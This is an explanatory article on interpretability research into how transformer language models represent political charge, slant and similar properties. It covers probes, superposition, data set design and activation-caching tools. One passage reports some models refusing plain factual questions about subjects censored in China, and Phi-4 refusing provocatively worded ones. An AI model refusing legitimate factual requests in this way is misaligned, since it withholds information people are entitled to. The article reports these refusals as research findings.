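# Finding political charge and other broad topical properties inside transformer language models

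## What is being looked for, and where in the model

Transformer language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and compute how likely each possible next word is. In doing so, they produce a very large number of intermediate values. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work out what those values correspond to. Some of them study topical properties, which describe what a passage is about or how it treats its subject. Examples include its political slant, its sentiment, its theme and how controversial it is.

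Political charge is how politically loaded a subject is, whichever side the text favours. Most readers would say that the unfinished sentence "Socialism is" has more of it than "Granite is". Does anything inside the model differ between the two in a way that tracks political charge?

### Why the output does not settle it

*Does GPT-2 Represent Controversy?*, by an independent researcher, compares the predictions and internal values of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 20 prompts of the form "[Thing] is". Five subjects were politically controversial, five morally controversial, five neutral and abstract, and five neutral and concrete. The most likely next words did not differ between the groups, but the internal values did once the researcher subtracted their average over all the prompts. The values separated abstract social subjects from concrete physical ones, with no sign of a separate grouping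 by controversy. Twenty prompts are too few to conclude much about GPT-2, but the results illustrate that a model's internal values can differ even when its predictions are similar.

Asking the model for its opinion also has problems. The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave it to ten models in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). When the prompt didn't tell them to choose, four of the ten never picked an option. When the researchers forced a choice, small changes in wording changed the result. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and −3.2 when told to "state" its opinion. Combined with the change on the social scale, this shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden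 and Donald Trump on the same chart. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a different problem in the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. Their default answers closely matched the answers they gave when told to play a centrist, yet scoring the propositions one by one put them on the libertarian left.

A base model has learned only to predict text. To make an instruction-tuned model, developers train it further to follow instructions and behave as they want, for instance on pairs of answers with the better one marked. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the same 84 prompts, most of them openings of sentences, to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege". The instruction-tuned model gave neutral summaries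 on both topics. On a nonpolitical topic, the best way to cook a steak, the two versions gave much the same advice. The balanced answers alone do not show whether training removed the partisan material or only kept it out of the text.

Tam is also wary of the common finding that language models lean left, because a forced-choice test cannot distinguish a model with a liberal bias from one whose default picks happen to match liberal positions on that questionnaire. Studying output is still the right way to learn how a chatbot treats its users, and Röttger and colleagues recommend doing so under realistic conditions, but what the model represents internally is a separate question.

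### One prompt, followed through a model

Suppose the model is Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt is "Socialism is". The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), perhaps "Social", "ism" and "is". It then looks up each token's embedding, a stored list of 4,096 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the vector that every later step reads from and adds to.

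The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens: a head takes a weighted mix of what stands in the residual streams of the current token and the earlier ones, transforms it, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The second part is a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately and adds its result too. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, give the update in full; in outline it is

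r(layer ℓ) = r(layer ℓ−1) + output of the heads + output of the MLP

The residual stream vector at any point is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

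At the token "is", both prompts start with the same 4,096 numbers, because the embedding depends only on the token. Information about socialism or granite can reach that position only through the attention heads. If the vectors at "is" differ at layer 18, the model has carried something over from the subject, and a researcher can ask what it is. After layer 32, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities. A difference at layer 18 may well leave the most likely next word unchanged.

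An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token. Researchers have to choose where to record activations. Tam used the residual stream at layer 18. Kim and colleagues instead recorded the output of each attention head before it enters the residual stream. Llama-2-7b-chat, one of their three models, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 places to look for a single property.

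### Directions and projections

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The arithmetic is the same in two. Imagine a model with only two numbers per token, in which political charge increases along the direction w = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1. To project an activation onto w, multiply the matching entries and add up (the dot product):

- "Socialism is", activation (2.5, 2): 2.5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.1
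- "Granite is", activation (−1, 0): −1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6
- "Arithmetic is", activation (2, 0): 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2

Projecting an activation onto w gives a single number, so two activations that differ only at right angles to w get the same score. Tam's partisan score is the same sum over 4,096 entries, s = h·ω, where h is the activation and ω is the direction. A positive score means the text leans Republican.

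Researchers can also use a direction to change the model's activations. Adding 3w to the activation for "Granite is" moves it to (0.8, 2.4) and raises its projection by 3, to 2.4. Doing this while the model generates text is called steering.

Of the three scores, the one for arithmetic looks wrong, because it is well above the score for granite even though arithmetic is no more political. The explanation involves how properties share the space.

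### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

Nothing guarantees that a property lies along a direction at all. The assumption that it does is the linear representation hypothesis. In one common form it treats an activation as a weighted sum,

h = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

where each w is the direction of one property (most papers write "feature") and each z is the strength of that property in the text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea much of its present currency. They argue that neural networks do most of their computing with linear operations, and that a later layer can pick out a direction in one step, whereas a more tangled arrangement would take several.

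Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds, partly because they mean different things by it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the different versions. The strong version, that every property a network uses lies along a direction, has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that some properties do, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a property that failed the test was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues would prefer each claim to be limited to a stated property, model, place in the model and set of texts.

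How a property is defined can affect whether a probe finds it. In one experiment, researchers probed a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy reached 99%. An analyst who had tried only the first labels might have concluded that the model did not store the board linearly. The risk of a similar mistake may be greater with "political", which is a much vaguer label than "black".

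Superposition concerns the number of properties. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and text has many more properties than that. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) puts the squeeze in terms of vocabulary alone: more than fifty thousand tokens have to fit into a few thousand dimensions at most. A model can still represent more properties than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, but then the projection onto one direction picks up some of the others. With m properties in d dimensions, and directions of length 1,

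w₁·h = z₁ + z₂(w₁·w₂) + … + zₘ(w₁·wₘ), where m > d

Everything after z₁ is interference. Overlapping directions cause it even with two properties in two dimensions, as happened with "Arithmetic is". Suppose abstractness lies along (1, 0). This direction overlaps with w by 0.6, so a subject with abstractness 2 and no political charge still scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to store more properties than they have dimensions, even though the properties then interfere with one another. They trained toy models to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a property at strength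 1 adds about 0.31 to its neighbour's reading. This interference does little harm if the two properties seldom occur together, and a non-linear step can filter out some of it. Larger spaces can hold many more properties with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated the number of dimensions needed when every property must be readable by a dot product. If at most k of m properties are present at once, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and no scheme can do much better. The requirement therefore grows much faster with the number of properties present together than with the total number of properties. With non-linear ways of reading, it grows only in proportion to k.

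They also point out that the best vector for reading a property need not be the direction along which the model stores it. In the two-dimensional example, replacing w with b = (0, 1.25), which is at right angles to abstractness, removes the false reading: the scores become 2.5 for socialism and 0 for both granite and arithmetic. But the model still stores charge along w, so steering by adding b would push it in a somewhat different direction.

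Even a successful probe shows only that a property is present in the activations. To show that the model uses the property, researchers have to alter it and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks the kinds of evidence about a property and places successful probes near the bottom.

### Grammar, facts and topics

Much of what researchers have found in activations is not topical. This sentence can serve as an example: "The senators who met in Paris, the capital of France, were calling the tax a theft from working families."

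The sentence has several properties that a writer can change independently. Its grammar requires "were" to agree with "senators" rather than the nearer "France". It contains a fact, that Paris is the capital of France. It also has a subject, taxation, and a hostile slant on that subject. Replacing Paris and France with Rome and Italy changes the fact but not the politics. If "a theft from working families" becomes "a fair share from wealthy ones", the slant reverses, while the grammar and geography stay the same. The political charge hardly changes in that second edit, because the sentence is about a disputed tax either way.

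Topical properties are harder to identify than grammatical agreement or factual recall. Agreement links two identifiable words, and a question about a capital city has one right answer, but slant builds up over a passage and may not appear in any single token. Counting words does not capture slant well either. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Directions, Not Words* that older topic models have trouble with tone or abstract ideas because they describe a theme as a list of words.

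### From image classifiers to politics

The search for meaningful directions began with word embeddings. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The result was less general than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues note that one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one.

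The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), at each layer of a trained image recognition network, without changing the network itself. Each classifier predicted the image's category from the activation h, with softmax turning the scores into probabilities. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probes' error fell almost continuously, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured. In language models, by contrast, studies of sentiment and political perspective tend to get their best readings from the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem.

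Researchers then used probes to study language, especially grammar. In 2019 Hewitt and Manning recovered the distances between words in a sentence's grammatical tree with a probe that they kept linear so that it could not learn to parse sentences by itself. Researchers later looked for broader properties, including sentiment, place, time and truthfulness, and in 2025 Kim and colleagues presented what they believed to be the first search for a linear representation of political perspective. By Lee and colleagues' count, the number of new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" rose from 11 in 2023 to 447 in 2025.

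A full study of a topical property has six steps. Researchers define the property and collect texts labeled for it. They record the model's activations on those texts and fit a probe. Then they test the probe on new subjects, in case it has learned only the vocabulary of its training examples. To find properties that nobody has labeled, they use unsupervised methods, chiefly sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of learned directions. Finally, they change the activations along a direction to see whether the model's text changes too.

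## Defining political charge and building labelled examples

A linear probe learns to predict whatever label its training texts have. If researchers call the label "political" but assign it by the author's party, the probe will learn to distinguish Republican authors from Democratic ones. Researchers therefore have to define "political" first, then find texts that differ in that respect and in as little else as possible.

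### Five meanings of "political"

Subject matter here means whether a text is about politics. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, call this "politicalness" and treat it as a yes-or-no question about the main topic. They would have preferred to ask whether the text expresses a political opinion, because an encyclopedia article can cover an election without supporting anyone, but their labels weren't detailed enough.

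Political charge is how loaded a subject or passage is. It comes in degrees, and the wording can add to it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: liberal charged, liberal neutral, neutral, conservative neutral and conservative charged. The charged liberal question about the US border includes the phrase "racist border militarization", the charged conservative one includes the complaint that the country "is being invaded", and the neutral one is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

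Slant is the side a text favours. In the labelling guide of *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a question about "abortion" counts as neutral and one about "protecting abortion rights" counts as left. "Stricter gun control" counts as left and "protecting gun rights" as right.

Controversy is how much people disagree about a subject, which need not be political. Football fans, for example, argue about video referees. A subject can also be politically charged even when few people disagree about it, as slavery is in the United States, where almost nobody now defends it.

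Under a censorship regime, a topic's sensitivity depends on what the government restricts, regardless of public opinion. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked language models about subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors, such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Some Chinese models refused even a plain factual question, which fits censorship. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only when the wording was provocative, which looks more like a reaction to political charge.

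A few hard cases show how the five come apart. The entries are judgements that most American readers would probably share.

| Text | About politics? | Charge | Slant | Controversy | Censored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral report on a new abortion law | yes | high | none | high | no |
| Angry post about a football referee | no | low | none | high among fans | no |
| Note on how the Senate numbers its bills | yes | low | none | low | no |
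| "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" | yes | high | none | low outside China | in China |
| A senator's "Happy Festivus" tweet | no | low | none | low | no |

Labelling political charge by how heated the language is would reverse the first two rows. The football post would have high charge if its author were angry about players kneeling during the national anthem, even though the subject would still be football. Charge also depends on place and time, so each label needs a country and a rough date.

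Researchers have studied slant far more than charge, so most of the available labels are for slant. When Volf and Simko searched three public repositories, they found 12 data sets with labels for left and right but only two with an explicit label for whether a text was political, and no paper devoted to that question. The labels in those two data sets describe subject matter, which is not the same as charge. OpenAI's prompts vary charge separately from slant, but the company wrote them to grade ChatGPT's answers, not to train probes.

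### Scores from votes in Congress

Kim and colleagues labelled US lawmakers with DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists compute from roll-call votes. Nobody has to read a speech or decide which bills are liberal. A statistical model takes the record of who voted yes and no, and finds positions for the members that make those votes as likely as possible. Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, start from a simple model of this type:

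P(member i votes yes on bill j) = Λ(βⱼ(xᵢ − αⱼ))

Here xᵢ is the member's position, and αⱼ is the position at which a member is equally likely to vote either way. βⱼ measures how sharply the bill divides members, and Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If β = 2 and α = 0, a member at 0.8 votes yes with probability 0.83 and a member at −0.8 with probability 0.17. DW-NOMINATE applies the same idea with a different curve. Its main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

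The model assumes that members vote yes if they prefer the bill to the status quo. Some on the far left, however, vote against their own party's moderate bills in protest. Because this puts them on the same side as Republicans, the model places them closer to the centre. For the House of 2021–2023, a standard model ranked the six progressive Democrats nicknamed the Squad between 56th and 187th most liberal. Once Fowler and Lewis allowed for protest votes, the six took six of the top seven places. The correction is smaller with NOMINATE's curve. Still, *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* (Lewis, 2026) describes the same problem in NOMINATE scores from the previous Congress, and Kim and colleagues took their labels from those scores. A probe that placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez where her speeches suggest would therefore score worse against these labels.

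To create prompts for these labels, Kim and colleagues asked each model for a statement by a given politician and began its answer with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". They did this for 552 people, including the president and members who joined partway through. Using one template removes any difference in topic or tone, so only the name varies between prompts. The probe might pick up the politician's ideology from the name, or only the party. Kim and colleagues also say the models may have memorised the scores, which is partly why they tested the probes on essays and news outlets.

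### Tweets and news outlets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, objects that a vote score contains no information about how partisans talk. Tam instead used 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labelled with its author's party. These are real texts, but many have no slant. For example, the Republican senator Rand Paul tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, and each of those tweets is labelled Republican.

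Tam acknowledges that the resulting direction captures whatever separates the two parties' tweets, which includes opinions but also favourite topics, slogans and attitudes to whoever is president. Politicians also write differently from most people. Volf and Simko cite earlier research in which classifiers were over 90% accurate on tweets by politicians and politically vocal users, but barely 65% on those by ordinary users.

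Vocabulary is the hardest of these to remove because word choice is part of slant. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scores Reddit comments from −1 to 1 by the words and phrases they share with Democratic or Republican speeches in the 2021 Congressional Record, on the grounds that the two sides discuss different topics and choose different words for the same thing. That is a reasonable way to measure comments, but a probe that had learned only the same word list would show only that the model distinguishes words, which is already known.

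Ad Fontes Media, an American company that rates news outlets, has used human analysts to score over 94,600 articles and shows from more than 4,770 sources. Three analysts rate each item together over Zoom, one who identifies as left-leaning, one as centrist and one as right-leaning. According to the company's *Certified Reliable News Sources*, analysts start with 30 hours of training. An outlet's score is an average, which is a problem for measuring political charge because a score near zero can mean either little political content or a lot of it in both directions. In the company's explanation, which Poynter (2023) published, *The Joe Rogan Experience* is closer to the middle than *The Wall Street Journal* because the podcast has both strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing episodes.

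Kim and colleagues applied these ratings to 400 outlets, again with prompts that contained little besides the name. Other researchers copy an outlet's rating onto each of its articles. Five of the seven news data sets that Volf and Simko collected have such labels, taken from the rating company AllSides. An earlier check had found that ratings of individual articles differed from the outlet's rating in only 3.11% of cases. But when Volf and Simko ran a politicalness classifier on one of the largest sets, it marked about two thirds of the articles as non-political, and they read examples to confirm that most of these were in fact non-political. A weather report from a conservative site still has the label "right", and a probe can learn the outlet's house style from such articles but not its politics.

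### Matched questions and generated statements

Researchers can also write their own texts, in pairs that differ mainly in the property of interest. Frank wrote 24 questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors, including Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and paired each with a control question on a subject unconnected with the party. A second set has 32 questions on eight topics, in neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative wordings. Each of these is paired with a question about a close parallel elsewhere. For example, Tiananmen is paired with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, and Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans.

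The parallels control well for violence and hostile wording. But the censored questions are about China and the parallels are not, so a probe could separate the two groups by country alone. Questions about Chinese railways or cooking would help rule that out.

The choice of questions can change the political direction. In the Chinese model GLM-4-9B, Frank compared a political direction with the direction for refusing harmful requests, using cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles). At layer 6 the similarity was 0.93 when the political direction came from the narrower set of questions and 0.16 when it came from the broader set. A researcher who used only the narrower set would have concluded that the model represents politics and harm in nearly the same way.

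Language models can now also write the pairs. For *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025), Hu, Yang and colleagues took 970 headlines from AllSides and asked GPT-4o for a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each event. Both sides therefore cover the same events, which neither the tweets nor the news articles guarantee. In *Persona Perspectives* (2026), Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee generated opposing statements on 12 controversial topics, such as election integrity, expecting liberals to endorse one statement in each pair and conservatives the other. They call these expectations hypotheses because a language model supplied them.

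Generated text has patterns of its own that a classifier can learn instead of political leaning. Volf and Simko trained four text classifiers on short statements by GPT-4. On held-out statements from the same set, the classifiers scored about 99 out of 100 on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses. On texts from other sources they scored 54 to 57, where guessing gives roughly 50. These were full classifiers, not probes, but a probe trained on the same statements could fail in the same way, by learning how GPT-4 imitates a conservative.

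### Tone, length and tokens

Politically charged writing tends to be angry, which makes it hard to separate charge from tone. Tam found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to high-conflict rhetoric from both parties. Of the 30 tweets that activated it most, 16 came from one party and 14 from the other. The feature could represent either political charge or quarrelling in general. Politicians' tweets are not enough to tell which, because they include so few quarrels about anything other than politics.

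Labelled examples can also differ in length, which is easier to overlook. OpenAI's neutral question on one cultural topic, "Are young moms happy?", has four words, while the charged versions have 18 and 19. In Volf and Simko's collection, politicians' tweets average 18 words and most of the news sets average between 500 and 1,100. Their non-political texts include recipes, restaurant reviews and film summaries, so a classifier could do well by recognising these kinds of text. Theirs seems to have learned more than that, since average F1 for politicalness was still 91 to 93 when they left one source out of training and tested on it. For slant, the same test gave averages of only 49 to 61.

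Tokenization can also let a probe separate the classes without detecting political charge. Many researchers record the activation at the last token only. If the charged texts end in exclamation marks and the others in full stops, the token embedding is enough to tell them apart. Ending every text with the same words prevents this. If a probe on Llama still succeeds before the first layer, there is a mistake in the data. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so its texts also need equal numbers of tokens. Matching the counts takes some care, because rare words such as "gerrymandering" usually split into several tokens.

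### One axis or several

Almost all of these labels assume that political views fall on one line from left to right. This is a reasonable assumption for members of Congress today. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that Americans' party loyalties and policy views increasingly align, and one dimension accounts for most recent roll-call votes. It did not in the mid-twentieth century, because civil rights divided members along a different line. Kim and colleagues also warn that their findings may not carry over to less polarised countries.

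Hu and colleagues think that a single left-right axis confuses probes. They cite France's National Front, which is usually called far right although it has supported left-leaning economic policies. They replaced the axis with four: equality against markets, global against national, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. When they extracted a direction for each pole from Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality (left) and authority (right) had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. A left-right probe at layer 8 could easily mix up the two.

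Some topics are hard to label even with four axes. Hu and colleagues place guns on the liberty-authority axis, with liberty on the left. In American debates, however, it is usually the right that defends gun ownership as a liberty, and *From Constitutions to Control* labels "gun rights" as right. The same sentence about guns could therefore be labelled left in one data set and right in the other.

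### A data set for charge alone

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents charge, as opposed to politics, disagreement or anger. The design below is an illustration, for American English. It crosses two questions, whether a subject is political and whether people argue about it:

| | Contested | Uncontested |
|---|---|---|
| Political | background checks on gun buyers, limits on abortion, asylum rules | how the Senate numbers its bills, the layout of the Senate chamber |
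| Not political | video referees, pineapple on pizza, open-plan offices | granite, boiling an egg, the tides |

Only subjects that are both political and contested count as politically charged. A probe that detects politics in general would wrongly flag the numbering of bills, and one that detects disagreement in general would wrongly flag whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

With 20 subjects in each of the four cells and six texts on each subject, the set has 480 texts. For every subject the researcher writes one text in favour, one against and one that takes no side, each in a calm and an angry version. This balances slant within the charged cell, provided that being for or against each subject corresponds to the two political sides. It also means that taking a side and losing one's temper are equally common in all four cells. None of the texts names a person, and all end with the same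 sentence. One matched pair might be:

- "Background checks are ruining gun sales and nobody in charge cares. That is where things stand."
- "Video referees are ruining football and nobody in charge cares. That is where things stand."

The cell chosen for each subject is only the researcher's opinion, so it needs checking. Panels like those at Ad Fontes, with one rater each from the left, centre and right, could score every subject for charge, and the researcher would drop any subject the raters disagree on.

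For testing, the researcher sets aside five whole subjects from each cell, which gives 120 test texts and leaves 360 for training. If the researcher picked 120 texts at random instead, the probe would train on some texts about background checks and be tested on others. Closely related subjects, such as background checks and bans on assault rifles, should stay on the same side of the split. Kozlowski and colleagues took a similar precaution with true and false statements drawn from 1,149 Wikipedia articles, holding out all the statements from 230 of the articles.

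Even on unseen subjects, a linear probe could pass this test without finding anything specific to charge. It could add a score for "political" to a score for "contested" and set the threshold high enough that only texts with both get over it. To check for this, the researcher compares the probe's average score in the four cells:

extra = (political contested − political uncontested) − (non-political contested − non-political uncontested)

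If the averages are 2, 1, 1 and 0, in the order of the formula, the extra is (2 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 0, and the probe may only be adding the separate effects of politics and dispute. If they are 3, 1, 1 and 0, the extra is (3 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 1, which suggests that the model represents something about political disputes beyond those two effects.

Balancing the examples for tone produces some odd sentences. Hardly anyone writes an angry post about granite, and a model may well respond to that oddness. To guard against this, the researcher can repeat the comparison on the calm texts alone, though this leaves only half the data.

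## Recording activations and comparing them directly

Researchers run each text through the model and save the activations they want to study. This step, called activation caching, usually has to happen only once, because a trained model's weights are fixed and the same text gives the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences.

Researchers copy activations using hooks, which are short functions attached to chosen points in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 18. When the computation reaches that point, the software passes the current values to the hook, which copies them without changing the computation. The researcher saves each copy with the text's label, the layer and the token position. Fitting a probe or comparing two texts then only requires arithmetic on the saved values, which a laptop can often do even if the model needed a large graphics processor.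 Steering still requires running the model, because the later layers must be recomputed to see how they respond to a change.

### The tools at the end of 2026

TransformerLens, a free library created by the researcher Neel Nanda, can run a model on a text and return both the output and the activations with a single command. Until recently, its developers had to rewrite each type of model inside the library, so new models arrived late. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the version released in April, which attaches its hooks to the original code from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models. At release, it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The old way of loading models still works, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

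Switching loaders can change a study's numbers. The old loader adjusted the model's weights by default, in ways that change the activations but not the predictions, while the new one keeps the original weights. Anyone repeating an older experiment should therefore turn on the compatibility mode described in TransformerLens's migration guide. One of the old adjustments "centres" the weights so that the entries within each vector average zero, which is easy to confuse with subtracting the average over a set of prompts.

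nnsight, whose version 0.8.4 dates from November 2026, works with any model written in the PyTorch programming framework. Researchers write ordinary code that reads or edits a layer's output, and the library runs it at the right moment. The same code can run on a remote service called NDIF if the model is too big for the researcher's own machine. For speed there is interp-engine, which Lin (2026) announced in *Introducing: interp-engine*. It offers 34 standard reading points across architectures, and in its developers' tests it processed text over 40 times as fast as Hugging Face's own library on one large model. While checking its output against other tools, they found errors in several of those tools, so it is sensible to compare a few saved activations between two libraries before relying on either.

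### What to save

The amount of storage depends mainly on how many token positions a researcher keeps. For a study of tweets by members of Congress, Tam saved the last-token vector at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. With 190,491 tweets and 2 bytes per number, that is

190,491 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 50 GB

The activations for all positions took up 6.6 TB, about 132 times as much. Few tweets are 132 tokens long, so the larger figure probably includes higher-precision numbers or padding, the filler tokens that bring texts in a batch to the same length. If the padding comes after the text, recording the last position captures a filler token instead of the text's last token, and this mistake is easy to miss.

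Saving the attention heads' outputs takes no more space than saving the residual stream. In Mistral 7B, a model of similar size to Llama 3.1 8B, each of a layer's 32 heads produces 128 numbers, again 4,096 in total. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared the two using prompts that described 169 groups of Americans, such as Democrats aged 30 to 49. Robbani checked whether groups that answer Pew surveys more differently also have activations that are further apart. For groups defined by religion and party, the rank correlation was 0.60 at the best head and 0.26 at the best point in the residual stream. Robbani's explanation is that a signal in a few heads can get diluted in the residual stream's running total.

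Part of that gap is luck, because there are 1,024 heads to choose from and only 33 points in the residual stream. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best head in the top 5% of shuffles still had a correlation of at least 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group. In a fairer comparison, each location was chosen using three wordings of the prompt and scored on a fourth. The correlations for religion and party fell to 0.44 and 0.17, but heads still did clearly better than the residual stream for five of the six types of group. Head activations therefore seem worth saving, at least for this kind of property, but a researcher who searches all the heads needs to score the best one on fresh data.

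Most of the political studies record the activation at the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole text. Averaging over all the tokens may suit a long article better, because the activation at the last token may hold little information about the opening. Kozlowski and colleagues used both methods in Llama 3.1 8B to measure how the relations between concepts change when the model plays a liberal or a conservative. The two methods gave nearly the same pattern of changes (a correlation of 0.95), but the changes were about half as large with averaging.

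The best layer depends on the property and the purpose. Robbani's average over all heads was lowest in the first quarter of the layers for every type of group. It peaked in the second quarter for age and party, and in the last quarter for race and religion. Kozlowski and colleagues saved every fourth layer, which would cut Tam's 50 GB to 12.5 GB. They concentrated on layer 24 because the effects they were studying appeared only in the second half of the model. Tam chose layer 18 partly because steering at the last layer would leave no later layers to act on the change.

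### Twenty prompts in GPT-2

The simplest way to use saved activations is to compare them with one another, without fitting anything. The independent researcher who looked for controversy in GPT-2 did this. Chatbots hedge on political subjects, and the researcher wanted to know whether a base model already represents such subjects differently or whether later training creates the difference.

The experiment used 20 prompts of the form "[Thing] is", such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is", with five each on politically controversial, morally controversial, neutral abstract and neutral concrete subjects. The researcher used TransformerLens to record the residual stream at the final token, "is". The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token at each layer, so the last-token activations for all 20 prompts fit in less than a megabyte.

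Since the most likely next words did not tell the groups apart, the researcher calculated the cosine similarity for each of the 190 pairs of prompts:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of vector a. The result can also be negative, down to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In GPT-2 every pair came out so similar that the numbers were no use for telling the groups apart.

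The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) show how this can happen. Their dot product is 100 − 1 = 99 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. The large first entry, which they share, outweighs the second, where they differ. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

GPT-2's activations have a large shared part. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged the activations for each of the 1,000 most common tokens and measured how these averages spread around their overall mean. After the last layer, the overall mean had a length of 379, and a typical token's average was 115 away from it, a ratio of 0.30. If those differences pointed in unrelated directions, two tokens' averages would have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 0.30²), or 0.92. The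 20 prompts should be closer still, because they all end in the same token. A few entries account for much of the shared part. Adler and colleagues picked out 10 of GPT-2's 768 entries that are far larger than the rest, and such entries are nearly the same whatever the text. An entry that is 100 times the usual size in both activations adds 10,000 times as much to their dot product.

Averaging over tokens makes the problem worse, and more so for long texts. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) treats each token's activation as a shared vector plus random variation. Averaging leaves the shared vector intact while the variation partly cancels out. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the cosine is then roughly

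1 / √((1 + c/m)(1 + c/n))

where c is the squared size of the variation divided by the squared length of the shared vector. If c = 1, two single tokens have a cosine of 0.5, two texts of 10 tokens 0.91, and two texts of 100 tokens 0.99. If the neutral texts in a data set were longer than the charged ones, they would look more alike for that reason alone.

The researcher suspected that the repeated wording was hiding the differences between prompts, so they subtracted the average activation over the 20 prompts from each prompt's activation (mean-centring). After this step, but not before, the table of similarities at the last layer showed a split between abstract and concrete subjects rather than one by controversy. The researcher guessed that, for GPT-2, "[Thing] is" resembles the opening of an encyclopedia article more than that of an online argument, so the kind of subject matters more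 than whether people argue about it.

*The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models is implicitly driven by a Concreteness Effect* (Iaia and Choksi, 2025) compared people's judgements of how similar nouns are with the similarities between those nouns' representations inside language models. The two agreed to a significant extent. Concreteness accounted for a substantial part of the agreement, while the other word properties tested did not. A broad comparison of nouns is therefore quite likely to pick up concreteness first.

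### What mean-centring adds

Mean-centring also puts a pattern of its own into the data. With only two prompts, the centred vectors are always exact opposites, however similar the originals were. (10, 1) and (10, 0.9) also end up with a cosine of −1. With more prompts the effect is weaker but still there. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the dot product of their sum with itself is zero too. If there are n of them, all of length L, and the average cosine between different vectors is c̄, then

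0 = nL² + n(n − 1)L²c̄, so c̄ = −1/(n − 1)

For 20 prompts that is −1/19, or about −0.05. The figure is only approximate if the lengths differ.

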